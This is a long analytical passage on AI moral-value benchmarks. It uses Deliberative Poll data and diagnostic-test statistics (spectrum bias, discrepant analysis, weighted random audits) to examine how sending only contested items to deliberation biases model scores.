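The same nine polls covered 13 issues, and List and colleagues report how many participants put each option first at the start and at the end. The table below converts their counts into percentages and sorts the issues by initial support for the leading option. The last column shows the total shift between options, in percentage points. Salience is the researchers' own judgment of how much attention an issue had already received. The brackets contain the names or initials of Texas electricity companies.

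| Issue | Salience | Leading option, before | Same option, after | New leader | Total shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity policy (WTU) | low | 72% | 35% | no | 37 |
| Electricity policy (SWEPCO) | low | 69% | 29% | yes | 40 |
| New Haven airport | high | 69% | 66% | no | 7 |
| Electricity policy (CPL) | low | 68% | 16% | yes | 54 |
| British monarchy | high | 65% | 65% | no | 4 |
| Electricity policy (HL&P) | low | 63% | 59% | no | 9 |
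| Electricity policy (Entergy) | low | 62% | 38% | yes | 33 |
| Australian head of state | high | 52% | 20% | yes | 43 |
| Electricity policy (SPS) | low | 50% | 50% | no | 5 |
| Electricity goals (CPL) | moderate | 45% | 27% | yes | 28 |
| Electricity goals (WTU) | moderate | 42% | 26% | yes | 23 |
| New Haven revenue sharing | low | 40% | 34% | yes | 28 |
| Electricity goals (SWEPCO) | moderate | 37% | 16% | yes | 32 |

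No option began with more than 72% support in the polls, so a 90% consensus rule would have sent all 13 issues to deliberation. The seven issues with a clear favourite, above 60%, can still be compared with the six without one.

The leading option changed on three of the seven issues with a clear favourite and on five of the other six. The triage proposal predicts this pattern, although with so few issues a gap of this size could easily be chance. However, an average of 26 percentage points moved between options in both groups, so opinion was no more stable on the issues with a clear favourite. Those favourites stayed ahead more often because they started with larger leads.

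The changes in agreement fit the proposal less well. List and colleagues measure agreement by adding up the squared shares of first choices, which gives the probability that two randomly chosen participants have the same favourite. Agreement fell on nine of the 13 issues. On average, it fell by 0.10 on the seven issues that began with a clear favourite and barely changed on the others. Participants who mostly agreed before the weekend therefore tended to leave it more divided. Favourites picked for their high initial support are likely to lose some of it by chance, but with samples of 130 to 340 people, chance is unlikely to explain drops of 30 or 50 points.

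The Texas results may be less dramatic than they look. In the WTU, SWEPCO and CPL polls, about a third of the participants had no recorded first choice of policy before the weekend, and most of them had one afterwards, so some of the shift comes from people who had not chosen at all. But this doesn't explain all of it. In the CPL poll, new wind or solar facilities were the first choice of 99 participants before the weekend and only 32 afterwards. Ten people had no recorded first choice afterwards, so at least 57 of the 99 must have moved to another option.

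The other feature is that participants were ranking options and might have liked several of them. Most of those who moved away from wind and solar in the CPL poll probably switched to energy conservation, which rose from 11% to 47%. Someone who switched may have approved of both all along. On a yes-or-no item about whether the state should build wind farms, the same person might have answered yes both before and after deliberating.

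### What DeliberationBench adds

DeliberationBench, with 65 proposals across 12 topics, ought to be a much better basis for this comparison, but it doesn't report how the polls' participants were split on each proposal beforehand. Readers therefore can't tell from the paper alone whether opinions changed less where they were already lopsided. Participants rated each proposal separately, such as "Make federal election day a national holiday," and for each one Hewitt and colleagues plot the average change in the poll against the average change among people who had discussed the topic with a chatbot.

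The comparison should be possible with other material. The researchers have released their data and code. For each proposal, they also report how many people in their chatbot experiment started as opponents, moderates or supporters. These counts could roughly stand in for the missing figures. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab publishes results for the whole sample and by party for the 2019 poll, which supplied nine of the proposals on taxes and benefits.

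The paper reports that, on average, the standard deviation of participants' ratings fell by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican fell by 0.31. Opinions in these polls therefore moved slightly closer together, whereas agreement fell on most of List and colleagues' issues. Both results can be true of the same discussion because the measures differ. When people give up extreme ratings, the standard deviation falls, even if they end up with a wider variety of favourites.

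The chatbot experiment also suggests a way to predict which items deliberation will change. In it, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, and three quarters of them discussed a policy topic, for ten minutes on average. Their opinions tended to shift on the same proposals, and in the same direction, as those of the polls' participants. People who chatted about travel showed no such association. Trying an item on about 250 people with a chatbot would cost far less than a weekend of deliberation. However, statistical significance doesn't show that the association is strong enough to pick out individual items. The chats also had the opposite effect on spread from the polls, with the standard deviation rising by about 0.1.

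### How much attention an issue has already had

People who have heard an issue debated for years may have little left to learn from a weekend of discussion. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues tested this with an experiment inside the New Haven poll (*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, 2010). The year before, the region's main newspaper had run 74 articles on expanding the local airport but had mentioned revenue sharing only seven times.

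The organisers interviewed 1,032 residents by telephone, and 133 came to the weekend in March 2002. Half of the small groups discussed the airport on Saturday morning and revenue sharing in the afternoon, and the other half did the reverse. Everyone filled in the questionnaire again at midday, when they had received the briefing papers on both issues but had discussed only one.

Farrar and colleagues measured average opinion on scales from −1 to 1. Each scale subtracts support for one policy from support for another:

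| Change in average opinion by midday | Had discussed the issue | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| From local control towards non-compulsory sharing | 0.313 | −0.012 |
| From compulsory towards non-compulsory sharing | 0.085 | 0.039 |
| From expanding the airport towards ending its service | 0.168 | 0.085 |

Only the difference in the top row was statistically significant. Over the whole weekend, the two revenue-sharing averages moved by 0.356 and 0.220, and the airport average moved by 0.106. Average opinion on local control switched sides. The airport average fell, but the same option remained the favourite, with 69% of first choices before and 66% after.

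Farrar and colleagues attribute the contrast to salience. J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, notes that other Deliberative Polls have also found larger changes on less salient issues. But the airport issue also had a clear favourite from the start, while opinion on revenue sharing was scattered. A supporter of triage could therefore argue that deliberation changed the contested item and left the more settled one alone. An experiment with only two issues can't separate these explanations.

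The 13 issues can help show whether salience or division better predicts how much opinion changes, because the two don't go together in them. Several of the little-discussed electricity policies had clear favourites, but opinion on them still moved a lot, which counts against division. Salience is a somewhat better predictor. On average, 29 percentage points moved between options on low-salience issues, 28 on moderate ones and 18 on the three that had received most attention.

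Even so, salience is far from a reliable predictor of how much opinions shift. Australia's head of state was a high-salience issue, put to a national referendum, yet it had the second-largest shift. Support for a president appointed by parliament rose from 21% to 64%. Without Australia, the average shift for high-salience issues would be 5 points. The six Texas polls on electricity policy all count as low in salience, but their shifts range from 5 to 54 points.

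List and colleagues measured how discussion changed the share of participants whose rankings fit a common order. On average, this share rose by 0.141 for low-salience issues and 0.116 for moderate ones, and fell by 0.006 for high-salience ones. The high-salience questions had only three options each, which makes a good fit likely from the start, but the pattern remains after a rough correction for this. The evidence that discussion brings rankings closer to a common order on low-salience issues is therefore stronger than the evidence that it changes which option wins on them.

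The survey label for a highly salient issue can be wrong even if deliberation doesn't change people's opinions on it. Farrar and colleagues point out that years of public argument may have brought people close to the view they would hold with full information, or may have entrenched them far from it. A weekend of deliberation would have little effect in either case. Benchmark builders save money by skipping well-known issues because deliberation rarely changes opinions on them, but this doesn't show that the survey labels are right.

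### Whether learning explains the shifts

Participants learned a good deal in every poll that tested their knowledge. List and colleagues report that the average share of factual questions answered correctly rose by 22 percentage points across seven topics. The smallest gains were on the British monarchy (15 points) and the New Haven airport (18), which also had the smallest shifts in first choices among the tested topics. Australians gained 24 points on the head of state even though the issue had been in the news, which suggests that people can hear a lot about an issue without learning the relevant facts.

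The New Haven experiment gives stronger evidence because discussion topics were assigned at random. By midday, correct answers about revenue sharing had risen by 40 points among participants who had discussed it and by 6 points among those who had not. General knowledge of the region rose by 18 to 20 points in both groups, but only one group changed its views on local control. Any effect of learning must therefore have come from facts about the issue.

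Learning some of those facts could plausibly have changed people's minds. One question asked whether state law allows towns to share property-tax revenue, which it does. Before the weekend, people who thought this was illegal had no reason to choose voluntary agreements, the option that gained most. The item was fact-sensitive in that respect, so a short briefing might have produced part of the shift. But the participants had already received briefing papers at home, and those who had not yet discussed the issue hardly moved. They may not have read the papers, or they may have needed other people to explain what the facts meant for their own town.

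The experiment still doesn't prove that learning caused the shift. Discussion both increased knowledge and changed opinion, but the change in opinion could have come from arguments, sympathy or social pressure. The knowledge score for revenue sharing is also based on only two questions. To isolate the effect of facts, benchmark builders would have to give one random group the facts alone and another a full discussion.

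### Other explanations for stability and change

Near-unanimous items can look stable because of how researchers measure change. If the average rating is 9.5 out of 10, it can rise by no more than half a point, however much more convinced people become. A fall in agreement from 95% to 90% also looks small, although it doubles the minority. That change doesn't affect a majority label, but it matters to benchmark builders who record the full distribution of answers or care about small groups with good objections.

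The choice of topics matters more, because organisers of Deliberative Polls have little reason to spend money on questions that hardly anyone disputes. Stanford CDDRL's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues* presents one of the four polls in DeliberationBench as a success "even on the most contentious issues". Such polls can show how deliberation affects disputed questions, but they provide little evidence about items with 95% agreement. Opinions on the chosen issues may also be unusually easy to change, because organisers look for questions with trade-offs that the public hasn't yet considered. The changes in these polls would then overstate how much deliberation would change answers to an ordinary survey item, even one on which people are divided.

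Opinions can also change without deliberation, because of events in the news or because a second interview makes people think harder. Some polls check for this by questioning people who did not attend. In New Haven, the comparison group was the participants who had not yet discussed revenue sharing, and their average view of local control did not change. On the airport, however, opinion moved by 0.085 without a formal discussion, half as much as with one, and neither group moved further after midday. Farrar and colleagues suspect that participants had already discussed the airport with family and coworkers before the weekend.

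Schaekermann and colleagues ran a similar check on the task about places. Workers who only reconsidered their labels, or who saw that others disagreed but could not talk to them, did not become detectably more accurate, while those who had a discussion did. These comparison groups had only 24 and 26 members, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The two experiments suggest that discussion can have an effect that asking twice does not. But they don't justify attributing every before-and-after difference to discussion, especially for issues in the news.

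Participants also choose to attend. About one in eight of the New Haven residents interviewed came to the weekend, and they were more highly educated than the rest. People who give up two days to discuss tax revenue may be more willing than their neighbours to change their minds about it. A deliberated label from such a group could differ from the label the whole public would produce, on both consensus and contested items.

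### How well initial division predicts change

Division predicts whether a label flips much better than it predicts how far opinion moves, mostly because a narrower majority takes a smaller shift to reverse. The triage proposal can still work, provided that shifts large enough to overturn a near-unanimous verdict are very rare. The 13 issues allow a rough estimate of how often such shifts occur. On six of them, the leading option lost more than 20 percentage points, enough to reverse a 70–30 majority on a question with two answers. Reversing a 95–5 majority would take a loss of more than 45 points. Nine leading options started above 45% and so could have lost that much, and one did, in the CPL poll.

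If opinion moved equally far on every item in the hypothetical benchmark, deliberation would flip about 92 of the 200 contested items and 89 of the 800 consensus items. Deliberating on a contested item would therefore be about four times as likely to change its label. But the triage rule would miss the 89 consensus items, leaving almost half of the wrong labels in place.

The figure of 89 is probably too high. It comes from a poll with four options, many missing first answers and a topic that few Texans had thought about. When people agree on an item 95 to 5, it is often because the question is easy, as with gratuitous cruelty, and no briefing is likely to move them by 45 points. Items like the one about psoriasis and the public pool are exceptions, and nobody knows how common they are in value benchmarks. One case in nine is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to almost 50%. Builders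 who want a usable number will have to hold deliberations on some items that seem not to need them.

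## How selecting contested items can bias a benchmark

A benchmark's score can be misleading even when the triage rule sends exactly the right items to deliberation. The published benchmark may contain too many contested items, its labels may follow two different standards, or the tested model's answers may influence which labels the builders replace.

### Too many contested items

Deliberated labels are the expensive part of a benchmark, so its builders may want to publish only the items that have them. This changes what the overall score measures. Suppose two invented models answer the 1,000 items of the hypothetical benchmark. Model A agrees with the reference standard on 97% of the consensus items and 55% of the contested ones. Model B agrees on 90% and 70%. If $c$ is the share of contested items, a model's overall score is

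$$\text{score} = (1-c)\times a_{\text{consensus}} + c\times a_{\text{contested}}$$

where the two $a$ terms are its scores on each group.

| Share of contested items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.0% | 90.0% |
| 20% (the full benchmark) | 88.6% | 86.0% |
| 32% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| 50% | 76.0% | 80.0% |
| 100% (contested items only) | 55.0% | 70.0% |

A leads on the full benchmark, but B leads once contested items make up more than about 32% of it. Builders can exceed that share without meaning to. If they ask five people about each item and refer every item with a dissenter for deliberation, they will refer about 181 consensus items and 166 contested ones. On those 347 items, B leads by 80.4% to 76.9%. Reporting the plain average of the two group scores has a similar effect, even if all 1,000 items are public, because it gives the 200 contested items the same total weight as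 the 800 consensus items.

The resulting error is composition bias:

$$\text{bias} = (c_{\text{published}} - c_{\text{population}})\times(a_{\text{contested}} - a_{\text{consensus}})$$

If half of the published items are contested instead of a fifth, A's score drops by 12.6 points and B's by 6. Comparing the models doesn't cancel the error, because it is largest for the model whose two group scores differ most. Using the formula also requires deciding which population of questions the benchmark represents. A benchmark that represents only divisive questions has no composition bias if all its items are contested.

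Real models also perform differently on contested and uncontested items. On the forum dilemmas in Russo and colleagues' Moral Dilemma Dataset, models' acceptance rates were close to the commenters' when at least 90% of commenters agreed. Near an even split, the average gap was about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.3 for the pooled verdicts of several models, compared with 0.25 and 0.22 over the whole dataset. Keeping only the most divided dilemmas would therefore make both look worse, but it would not reverse their order as it does for A and B.

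The pattern comes partly from how the researchers measured the gap. A model that gave the majority verdict in every run would have a gap of 0.05 on a dilemma that splits 95 to 5 and 0.45 on one that splits 55 to 45. A model that accepted every action in half of its runs would show the opposite pattern. Russo and colleagues found that even the best models often stuck to a single verdict on divided dilemmas. Their measure penalises this, but a benchmark with majority labels would not. The effect of extra contested items on a benchmark score therefore depends on how its builders calculate the score.

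### Spectrum bias in medicine

Studies of diagnostic tests can have a similar problem, called spectrum bias, when they leave out some of the kinds of patients on whom doctors will use the test. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) describes studies that include very healthy people and severely ill people but nobody in between. The missing patients are the hardest to diagnose, so the test looks better than it will be in practice. A benchmark with too many contested items has the reverse problem, because the easy cases are missing.

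*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) gives an example from ultrasound scans for blood clots in the leg. One study enrolled every eligible patient in turn and found that scans by emergency clinicians caught 70% of the clots. Other studies, which did not enroll patients this way, reported 100%. Pavlou and colleagues suggest that these studies may have excluded complex cases, patients who were hard to scan, or ambiguous results.

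A model's score depends on the share of contested items in the benchmark, just as the overall agreement between two medical tests depends on the share of patients who have the disease, even if the tests themselves don't change. In a worked example from the FDA, a new test and an older one agree on 88.2% of people who have a disease and 98.2% of people who don't. If 23.2% of the people in the study have the disease, the tests agree on 95.9% of everyone, but if only 7% have it, they agree on 97.5%.

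According to Pavlou and colleagues, some researchers prefer the term "spectrum effect" because a result from a narrow group of patients is valid for that group. Likewise, 55% is the correct score for model A on contested items, but it would be wrong to present it as A's agreement with human moral judgment in general.

### Two standards in one score

Publishing all 1,000 items in their original proportions removes the composition bias. But 800 of the labels still come from a survey and 200 from deliberation, which can cause mixed-standard bias.

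A model that copies the survey's majority verdict on every item would match all 800 consensus labels, because those labels come from the survey. Deliberation would have flipped 40 of them, so the model would agree with deliberated judgment on only 760. On the contested items, it would match 140 labels and miss the 60 that deliberation flipped. A second model might always give the verdict people would reach after deliberation.

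| Model | Score with mixed labels | Score with deliberated labels throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the survey majority | 94.0% | 90.0% |
| Gives the deliberated verdict | 96.0% | 100.0% |

The mixed labels reduce a ten-point difference to two points. On the consensus items alone, the model that copies the survey scores higher than the other model, 100% to 95%. If the item about psoriasis and the public pool is among the 40, the other model loses credit for a verdict that people would agree with once they knew the facts.

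With two possible verdicts, every consensus item that deliberation would have flipped gives a model either a match it doesn't deserve or a miss it doesn't deserve. Let $F$ be the number of these items, $r$ the number on which the model repeats the survey verdict, and $N$ the number of items in the benchmark. Then

$$\text{mixed-standard bias} = \frac{r-(F-r)}{N} = \frac{2r-F}{N}$$

In the example, the bias ranges from −4 to +4 percentage points and is zero for a model that repeats 20 of the 40 mistaken verdicts. It therefore raises the score of a model that mostly reproduces common opinion and lowers the score of one that is better informed than the public.

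This can also change the order of models A and B. Suppose their scores on the consensus items, 97% and 90%, were measured against survey labels. If every item had a deliberated label, A's overall score could be anywhere from 84.6% to 89.4% and B's from 82.0% to 90.0%. If A repeats all 40 mistaken verdicts and B repeats no more than 26, B is the better model, although A leads on the mixed labels. We can't rule this out from the published scores, because nobody knows which 40 labels are wrong.

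Mixing the two kinds of labels also distorts comparisons between the two groups of items. The model that copies the survey gives the public's majority verdict on every item, yet it scores 100% on consensus items and 70% on contested ones. The lower score could be misread as a sign that the model matches public opinion less well on divisive questions. With survey labels on every item, it would score 100% on both groups.

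Diagnostic studies have this problem when researchers can't give everyone the best reference test, perhaps because it involves surgery. In differential verification, some people receive a different reference test instead. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) explains that this can bias the results if the two reference tests disagree about who has the disease.

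A hypothetical study of a tumour scan shows why the bias can go either way. Patients with a suspicious scan have a biopsy, and the researchers telephone everyone else a year later. Any slow-growing tumours the scan missed may cause no symptoms within the year, so the researchers count those scans as correct and overestimate the scan's accuracy. But if some patients develop new tumours after a correct scan, the researchers count these as tumours the scan missed and underestimate its accuracy.

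According to Stahlmann and colleagues, the direction of the bias depends on four things: how many people get the second reference test, the properties of the tests, the second test's measurement error, and how the researchers decide who gets which test. The direction is sometimes predictable. Pavlou and colleagues write that sensitivity and specificity both come out too high when a superior reference test checks the positive results and a different one checks the negative results. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test being evaluated identifies, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears.

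Survey labels in a benchmark correspond to the telephone call in the tumour study. One important difference is that the researchers in that study choose the reference test after seeing the result of the scan they are evaluating, whereas the triage rule chooses it using only human answers.

### When the tested model triggers the referral

Someone reviewing a model's mismatches will sometimes suspect that the label is wrong, for example when the model's answer may reflect the fact that psoriasis isn't contagious. Sending exactly those items to deliberation biases the score, even though it looks like a good use of money.

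Microbiologists learned about this bias from a practice called discrepant analysis. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* (Green, Black and Johnson, 1998) explains why laboratories used it. A new test may detect infections that the older reference test misses, and a direct comparison counts these as false alarms. Laboratories therefore ran a further test on the disputed samples and used its result to correct the reference. *A 30-Min Nucleic Acid Amplification Point-of-Care Test for Genital Chlamydia trachomatis Infection* reports retesting only the disputed samples for another reason, a shortage of time and money.

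McAdam (2000), in *Discrepant Analysis*, showed the flaw by replacing the further test with a coin. His invented example has 1,000 samples, and the coin decides 40 on which the two tests disagree. The following counts fit his percentages if the 40 are samples that only the new test found positive:

| | Before the toss | After the toss |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 155 | 175 |
| Only the new test positive | 40 | 20 |
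| Only the reference positive | 15 | 15 |
| Both tests negative | 790 | 790 |
| Sensitivity of the new test | 91.2% | 92.1% |
| Specificity of the new test | 95.2% | 97.5% |

The laboratory flips a coin for each of the 40 samples, and heads means infected. About 20 come up heads, and the laboratory changes their reference result to positive. The new test had already found these samples positive, so it now seems to have been right about them. The other reference results stay the same. Both measures improve, even though the coin has nothing to do with infection.

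Another series of tosses might produce a larger or smaller improvement, but none could make either measure worse. The laboratory retests only the samples on which the tests disagree, so a retest can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse.

Using a much better test to settle disagreements doesn't remove the bias. In the FDA's example, a new test and another test agree on 211 of 220 people. A third test, which the guidance treats as always right, agrees with the new test on eight of the other nine. This raises the new test's apparent agreement to 219 people, or 99.5%. But the first two tests are both wrong about seven of the people they agree on, and nobody rechecks those people. The new test is therefore right about 212 people, or 96.4%.

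Hadgu (2000), in *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method*, makes the same point about perfect resolving tests. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) concludes more cautiously that the method usually overestimates a test's performance. Both can be right, because the method can only raise a test's score, but the raised score may still be lower than the test's true performance. For instance, if the resolving test repeats the reference test's mistakes, a very good new test is still counted as wrong when it avoids them.

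In a benchmark, the effect could be large. Suppose a model departs from the survey label on 100 of 1,000 items and scores 90%. The builders send those 100 items to deliberation, which flips half of the labels. With two possible verdicts, every flipped label now matches the model, and its score rises to 95%. Tossing a coin for each item would have raised it by about as much. A second model that also scored 90%, but gave the survey verdict on the 50 items whose labels flipped, falls to 85%. Whichever model the builders examine gains an advantage over the others. A model that copies every survey label never triggers a referral, so it keeps a score of 100% even though it agrees with deliberated judgment on only 90% of the items in this example.

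*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect reference, reports that researchers typically advise against discrepant analysis. Some laboratories still use it. In *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay*, the researchers ran a third test on disputed specimens for four respiratory viruses and used the result that two of the three tests shared as the new standard. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, the researchers made better use of such retests. They reported that the third test supported the new system on 55 of 86 disputed results, but they did not reclassify any results. Benchmark builders could likewise publish the deliberations on a model's disputed items without changing its score. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) recommend also testing some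 cases on which the two original tests agree, as an audit sample does for consensus items.

### Where the analogy fails

If items are referred only because people disagreed about them, a model's score can fall. The referred items include ones on which the model had matched the survey label, and a new label can turn those matches into misses. Suppose A and B match 55% and 70% of the survey labels on the 200 contested items, and the builders replace all 200 labels by tossing a coin. Both models' expected scores on those items would then be about 50%, whereas under discrepant analysis the same coin would have raised both scores.

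FDA guidance makes the same distinction. It allows researchers to decide whether to use a second reference test based on the result of the first, but not based on the result of the new test. In a value benchmark, the survey is the first reference test and deliberation is the second, so the triage proposal is acceptable by this standard.

Part of the analogy still holds, because triage also leaves mistakes among the agreed cases uncorrected. These mistakes cause the mixed-standard bias.

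Even builders who don't use the tested model to detect contested items can accidentally let it influence which items they refer for deliberation. For example, they might reopen a consensus item because a well-known model gave a persuasive answer to it. Raters might also ask a chatbot before responding to the survey, which would be harder to notice.

Using a model's answers to decide which items to keep can lower that model's score relative to other models' scores. If a model matches 900 of 1,000 labels and the builders discard 100 of the matched items as too easy, its score drops from 90% to 88.9%. The score of another model that failed those 100 items would rise.

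### Benchmarks that keep only agreed items

Leaving out contested items can inflate models' scores. If the hypothetical benchmark contained only its 800 consensus items, A would score 97% instead of 88.6%, and B would score 90% instead of 86%. Medical researchers make the same mistake when they drop patients with intermediate results. The remaining patients clearly have the disease or clearly don't, and Stahlmann and colleagues warn that the test's accuracy may then look too high.

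ETHICS, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, is an early example of a benchmark built around broad agreement. They looked for moral scenarios with clear answers and set ambiguous ones aside. Each scenario therefore has a definite label, but a high score doesn't show how a model handles moral disputes.

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, built a benchmark entirely from questions without a consensus. They drew the questions from ten datasets covering moral dilemmas, cultural norms, controversial policies, matters of taste and unsolved scientific problems. Where they had the distribution of human answers, they generally kept a question only if no answer had more than 70% support. They then tested whether five models stayed neutral, instead of scoring them against the majority answer.

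The models were fairly neutral when they answered the questions directly, but they took sides much more often when they judged or debated two opposing answers. For example, a model might answer that it is debatable whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends, then favor one side when it has to compare an essay for each. A benchmark that scored only direct answers would miss this difference. The result also depends on the prompt. In early trials, GPT-4o often chose a side unless the instructions explicitly offered a neutral option.

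Some of the questions may be less contested than the benchmark's name suggests. Six of the ten datasets had no distribution of human answers, so the researchers had to rely on other signs of disagreement. For one item, "It is rude to bite your nails in public", a survey might well find a large majority on one side. Rewarding neutrality also assumes that a question should stay open. If deliberation would lead 80% of people to the same verdict, a definite answer may be more appropriate than a neutral one.

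VAL-Bench tests consistency instead. In one pair of prompts, the first asks the model to explain why sweatshops do more harm than good, and the second asks why they are a necessary part of economic development. An evaluator model scores how much the two answers agree, and Gupta and colleagues convert the average to a scale from 0 to 100. Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 68.8 and the chat version of GPT-5 scored 19.5.

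Refusals can raise these scores. A pair gets full marks if the model refuses both prompts and half marks if it refuses one, so a model that refused everything would score 100. Gupta and colleagues attribute much of the difference between models to refusals, but their figures suggest that refusals didn't raise Claude Haiku 3.5's score. It refused at least one prompt in about 46% of pairs, and its average on the remaining pairs works out at about 71, slightly above its overall score.

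VAL-Bench uses no human labels, so it avoids the bias that comes from labelling items by different standards, but it can't detect when a model consistently takes a bad position. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score well while favouring values many people find undesirable. Because the benchmark is drawn from Wikipedia's sections on controversies, it also doesn't show how a model answers questions that hardly anyone disputes.

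### The case for testing hard items

Some researchers would accept an excess of contested items because they think those are the questions that matter. Russo and colleagues suggest that people rely on moral advice most where opinion is divided, since they already know that it is wrong to take candy from a toddler. On this view, a benchmark full of obvious items wastes effort on questions nobody needs to ask a model.

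Their own dataset gives some reason for doubt. Its dilemmas are spread almost evenly across levels of agreement, so the people who posted them sought advice on one-sided cases about as often as on evenly split ones. Someone in a family quarrel may not realise that nearly every outsider would take the same side. But this evidence is also weak, because the researchers discarded about 93% of the original posts when rewritten versions still resembled forum posts, which may have changed the proportions.

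Contested items may separate models only slightly better than consensus items, even if every good model scores close to 100% on the consensus items. The two invented models differ by 15 points on contested items and 7 on consensus items, but scores near 100% vary less by chance, so the smaller difference is almost as easy to detect. If the models' errors are unrelated, researchers would need about 160 contested items or 190 consensus items to detect the difference four times out of five. That is a small reduction when each contested item requires a deliberation. The models also rank in opposite orders on the two groups, so neither group can replace the other as a more sensitive version of the same test.

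Mismatches on consensus items are also more serious than mismatches on contested ones. If a deliberation ends 55 to 45, a model that gives the minority verdict still agrees with nearly half of the informed participants, while a model that defends gratuitous cruelty agrees with almost nobody. Builders who want to know how a model handles disputes have good reason to test contested items heavily, provided they report that score separately. A score based only on contested items would put B ahead of A and hide the fact that B departs from the reference standard 80 times on the consensus items, compared with 24 times for A.

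## Correcting the bias with random audits and weights

To remove the bias that unchecked survey labels cause, builders also have to deliberate on some randomly chosen consensus items and give them extra weight in the score. Deliberating on more contested items doesn't remove this bias. Statisticians have worked out what the weights should be and how to divide a limited number of deliberations between contested and consensus items.

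### An unbiased score from a few deliberations

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, show how to combine many ratings from a cheap rater with a few from an expensive, more accurate one. Their cheap rater is usually an AI model, but a survey can take its place, with deliberation as the expensive rater. Each item then contributes

$$\Delta = G + (H-G)\,\frac{\xi}{\pi}$$

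Here $G$ is the model's score on the item against the survey label, 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, and $H$ is its score against the deliberated label. The symbol $\xi$ is 1 if a group deliberates on the item and 0 otherwise, and $\pi$ is the probability that the item goes to deliberation. The model's estimated score is the average of $\Delta$ over all items.

Suppose a model agrees with the misinformed majority about psoriasis and the public pool, so its survey score $G$ is 1. Deliberation would flip the label, so $H$ is 0, and the item has a one in ten chance of deliberation. Nine times out of ten, the item isn't deliberated and contributes its survey score of 1. One time in ten, it contributes 1 + (0 − 1)/0.1 = −9. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0, which is the score the model should get. The −9 is so extreme because it also makes up for similar items that nobody checked.

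The same cancellation works for any item whose chance is above zero, because $\xi/\pi$ is then 1 on average. The triage rule gives contested items a chance of 1 and consensus items a chance of 0. The fraction is undefined for consensus items, and leaving it out means they always contribute their survey scores, even when those scores are wrong. Weighting cannot fix this because no consensus items are deliberated.

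Medical statisticians reached the same conclusion. When giving everyone the best reference test is impractical, the FDA accepts studies that use it on all disputed cases and a random sample of the agreed ones. The agency knows of no valid way to estimate a test's accuracy from the disputed cases alone. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) lists 48 statistical methods for correcting results when only some patients get the best test. Many of these require assumptions about why doctors tested some patients and not others. Benchmark builders can avoid such assumptions by drawing items at random and recording each item's chance of being drawn.

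### Dividing 100 deliberations

How precise the estimate is depends on which items have the higher chances. For $T$ items drawn at random from a large population, Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the expected squared error:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{T}\left(\text{Var}(H) - E[(H-G)^2] + E\left[\frac{(H-G)^2}{\pi}\right]\right)$$

Only the last term depends on the chances. It is large when items whose survey scores are often wrong have little chance of deliberation. The policy that minimises the error for a given cost is

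$$\pi(x) = \min\left(\gamma\sqrt{u(x)},\ 1\right)$$

where $u(x)$ is the expected squared error of the cheap score, $(H-G)^2$, on items like $x$. In the full version, the factor $\gamma$ and the point at which the cap applies depend on what the two raters cost. When a benchmark already has survey labels for every item, $\gamma$ only has to make the chances add up to the number of deliberations the builders can afford.

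If an item has two possible verdicts, flipping its label always changes whether a model matches it. The squared error in the model's score is therefore 1 when the label flips and 0 when it doesn't, so $u(x)$ is the flip rate. This holds for every model, so one set of deliberations can work for all of them. With three or more verdicts, a model can be wrong under both labels, so the best audit probabilities may differ between models.

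In the hypothetical benchmark, the flip rate is 5% on the 800 consensus items and 30% on the 200 contested ones. The square roots of these rates are 0.224 and 0.548. Multiplying each by the number of items gives 179 and 110, so with 100 deliberations, about 62 should go to consensus items and 38 to contested ones. A consensus item then has a 7.8% chance of deliberation and a contested item a 19% chance. Contested items flip six times as often but are only about 2.4 times as likely to get deliberation, because the allocation uses the square root of the flip rate.

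The table compares this division with three others. The builders draw exactly the stated number of items from each group and weight the results by group size. The last column gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in the score of a model that copies the survey majority on every item. This model's true agreement with deliberated judgment is 90%.

| Consensus items | Contested items | Labels corrected | Typical error of the average |
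|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 30 | 4.1 points |
| 40 | 60 | 20 | 2.9 points |
| 62 | 38 | 14.5 | 2.5 points |
| 80 | 20 | 10 | 2.7 points |

Builders who want correct labels on individual items should use the top row, because deliberating on a contested item is six times as likely to find a wrong label as deliberating on a consensus item. They can expect about 30 corrections, compared with about 14.5 from the division that is best for estimating the average. But the top row gives the worst estimate of the model's average score, around 94% instead of 90%, and that four-point error would remain even after deliberating on all 200 contested items. Dividing the same 200 deliberations into 124 consensus and 76 contested items would reduce the typical error to 1.7 points.

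This model is a worst case for the triage rule because it repeats all 40 mistaken consensus verdicts, but builders have to check consensus items to learn how many of those mistakes a model repeats. Builders who want both corrected labels and a usable average might choose the 40–60 split, which finds two thirds as many wrong labels as the top row.

The cap matters only with a large budget. At about 527 deliberations, the formula covers every contested item, and any further deliberations go to consensus items.

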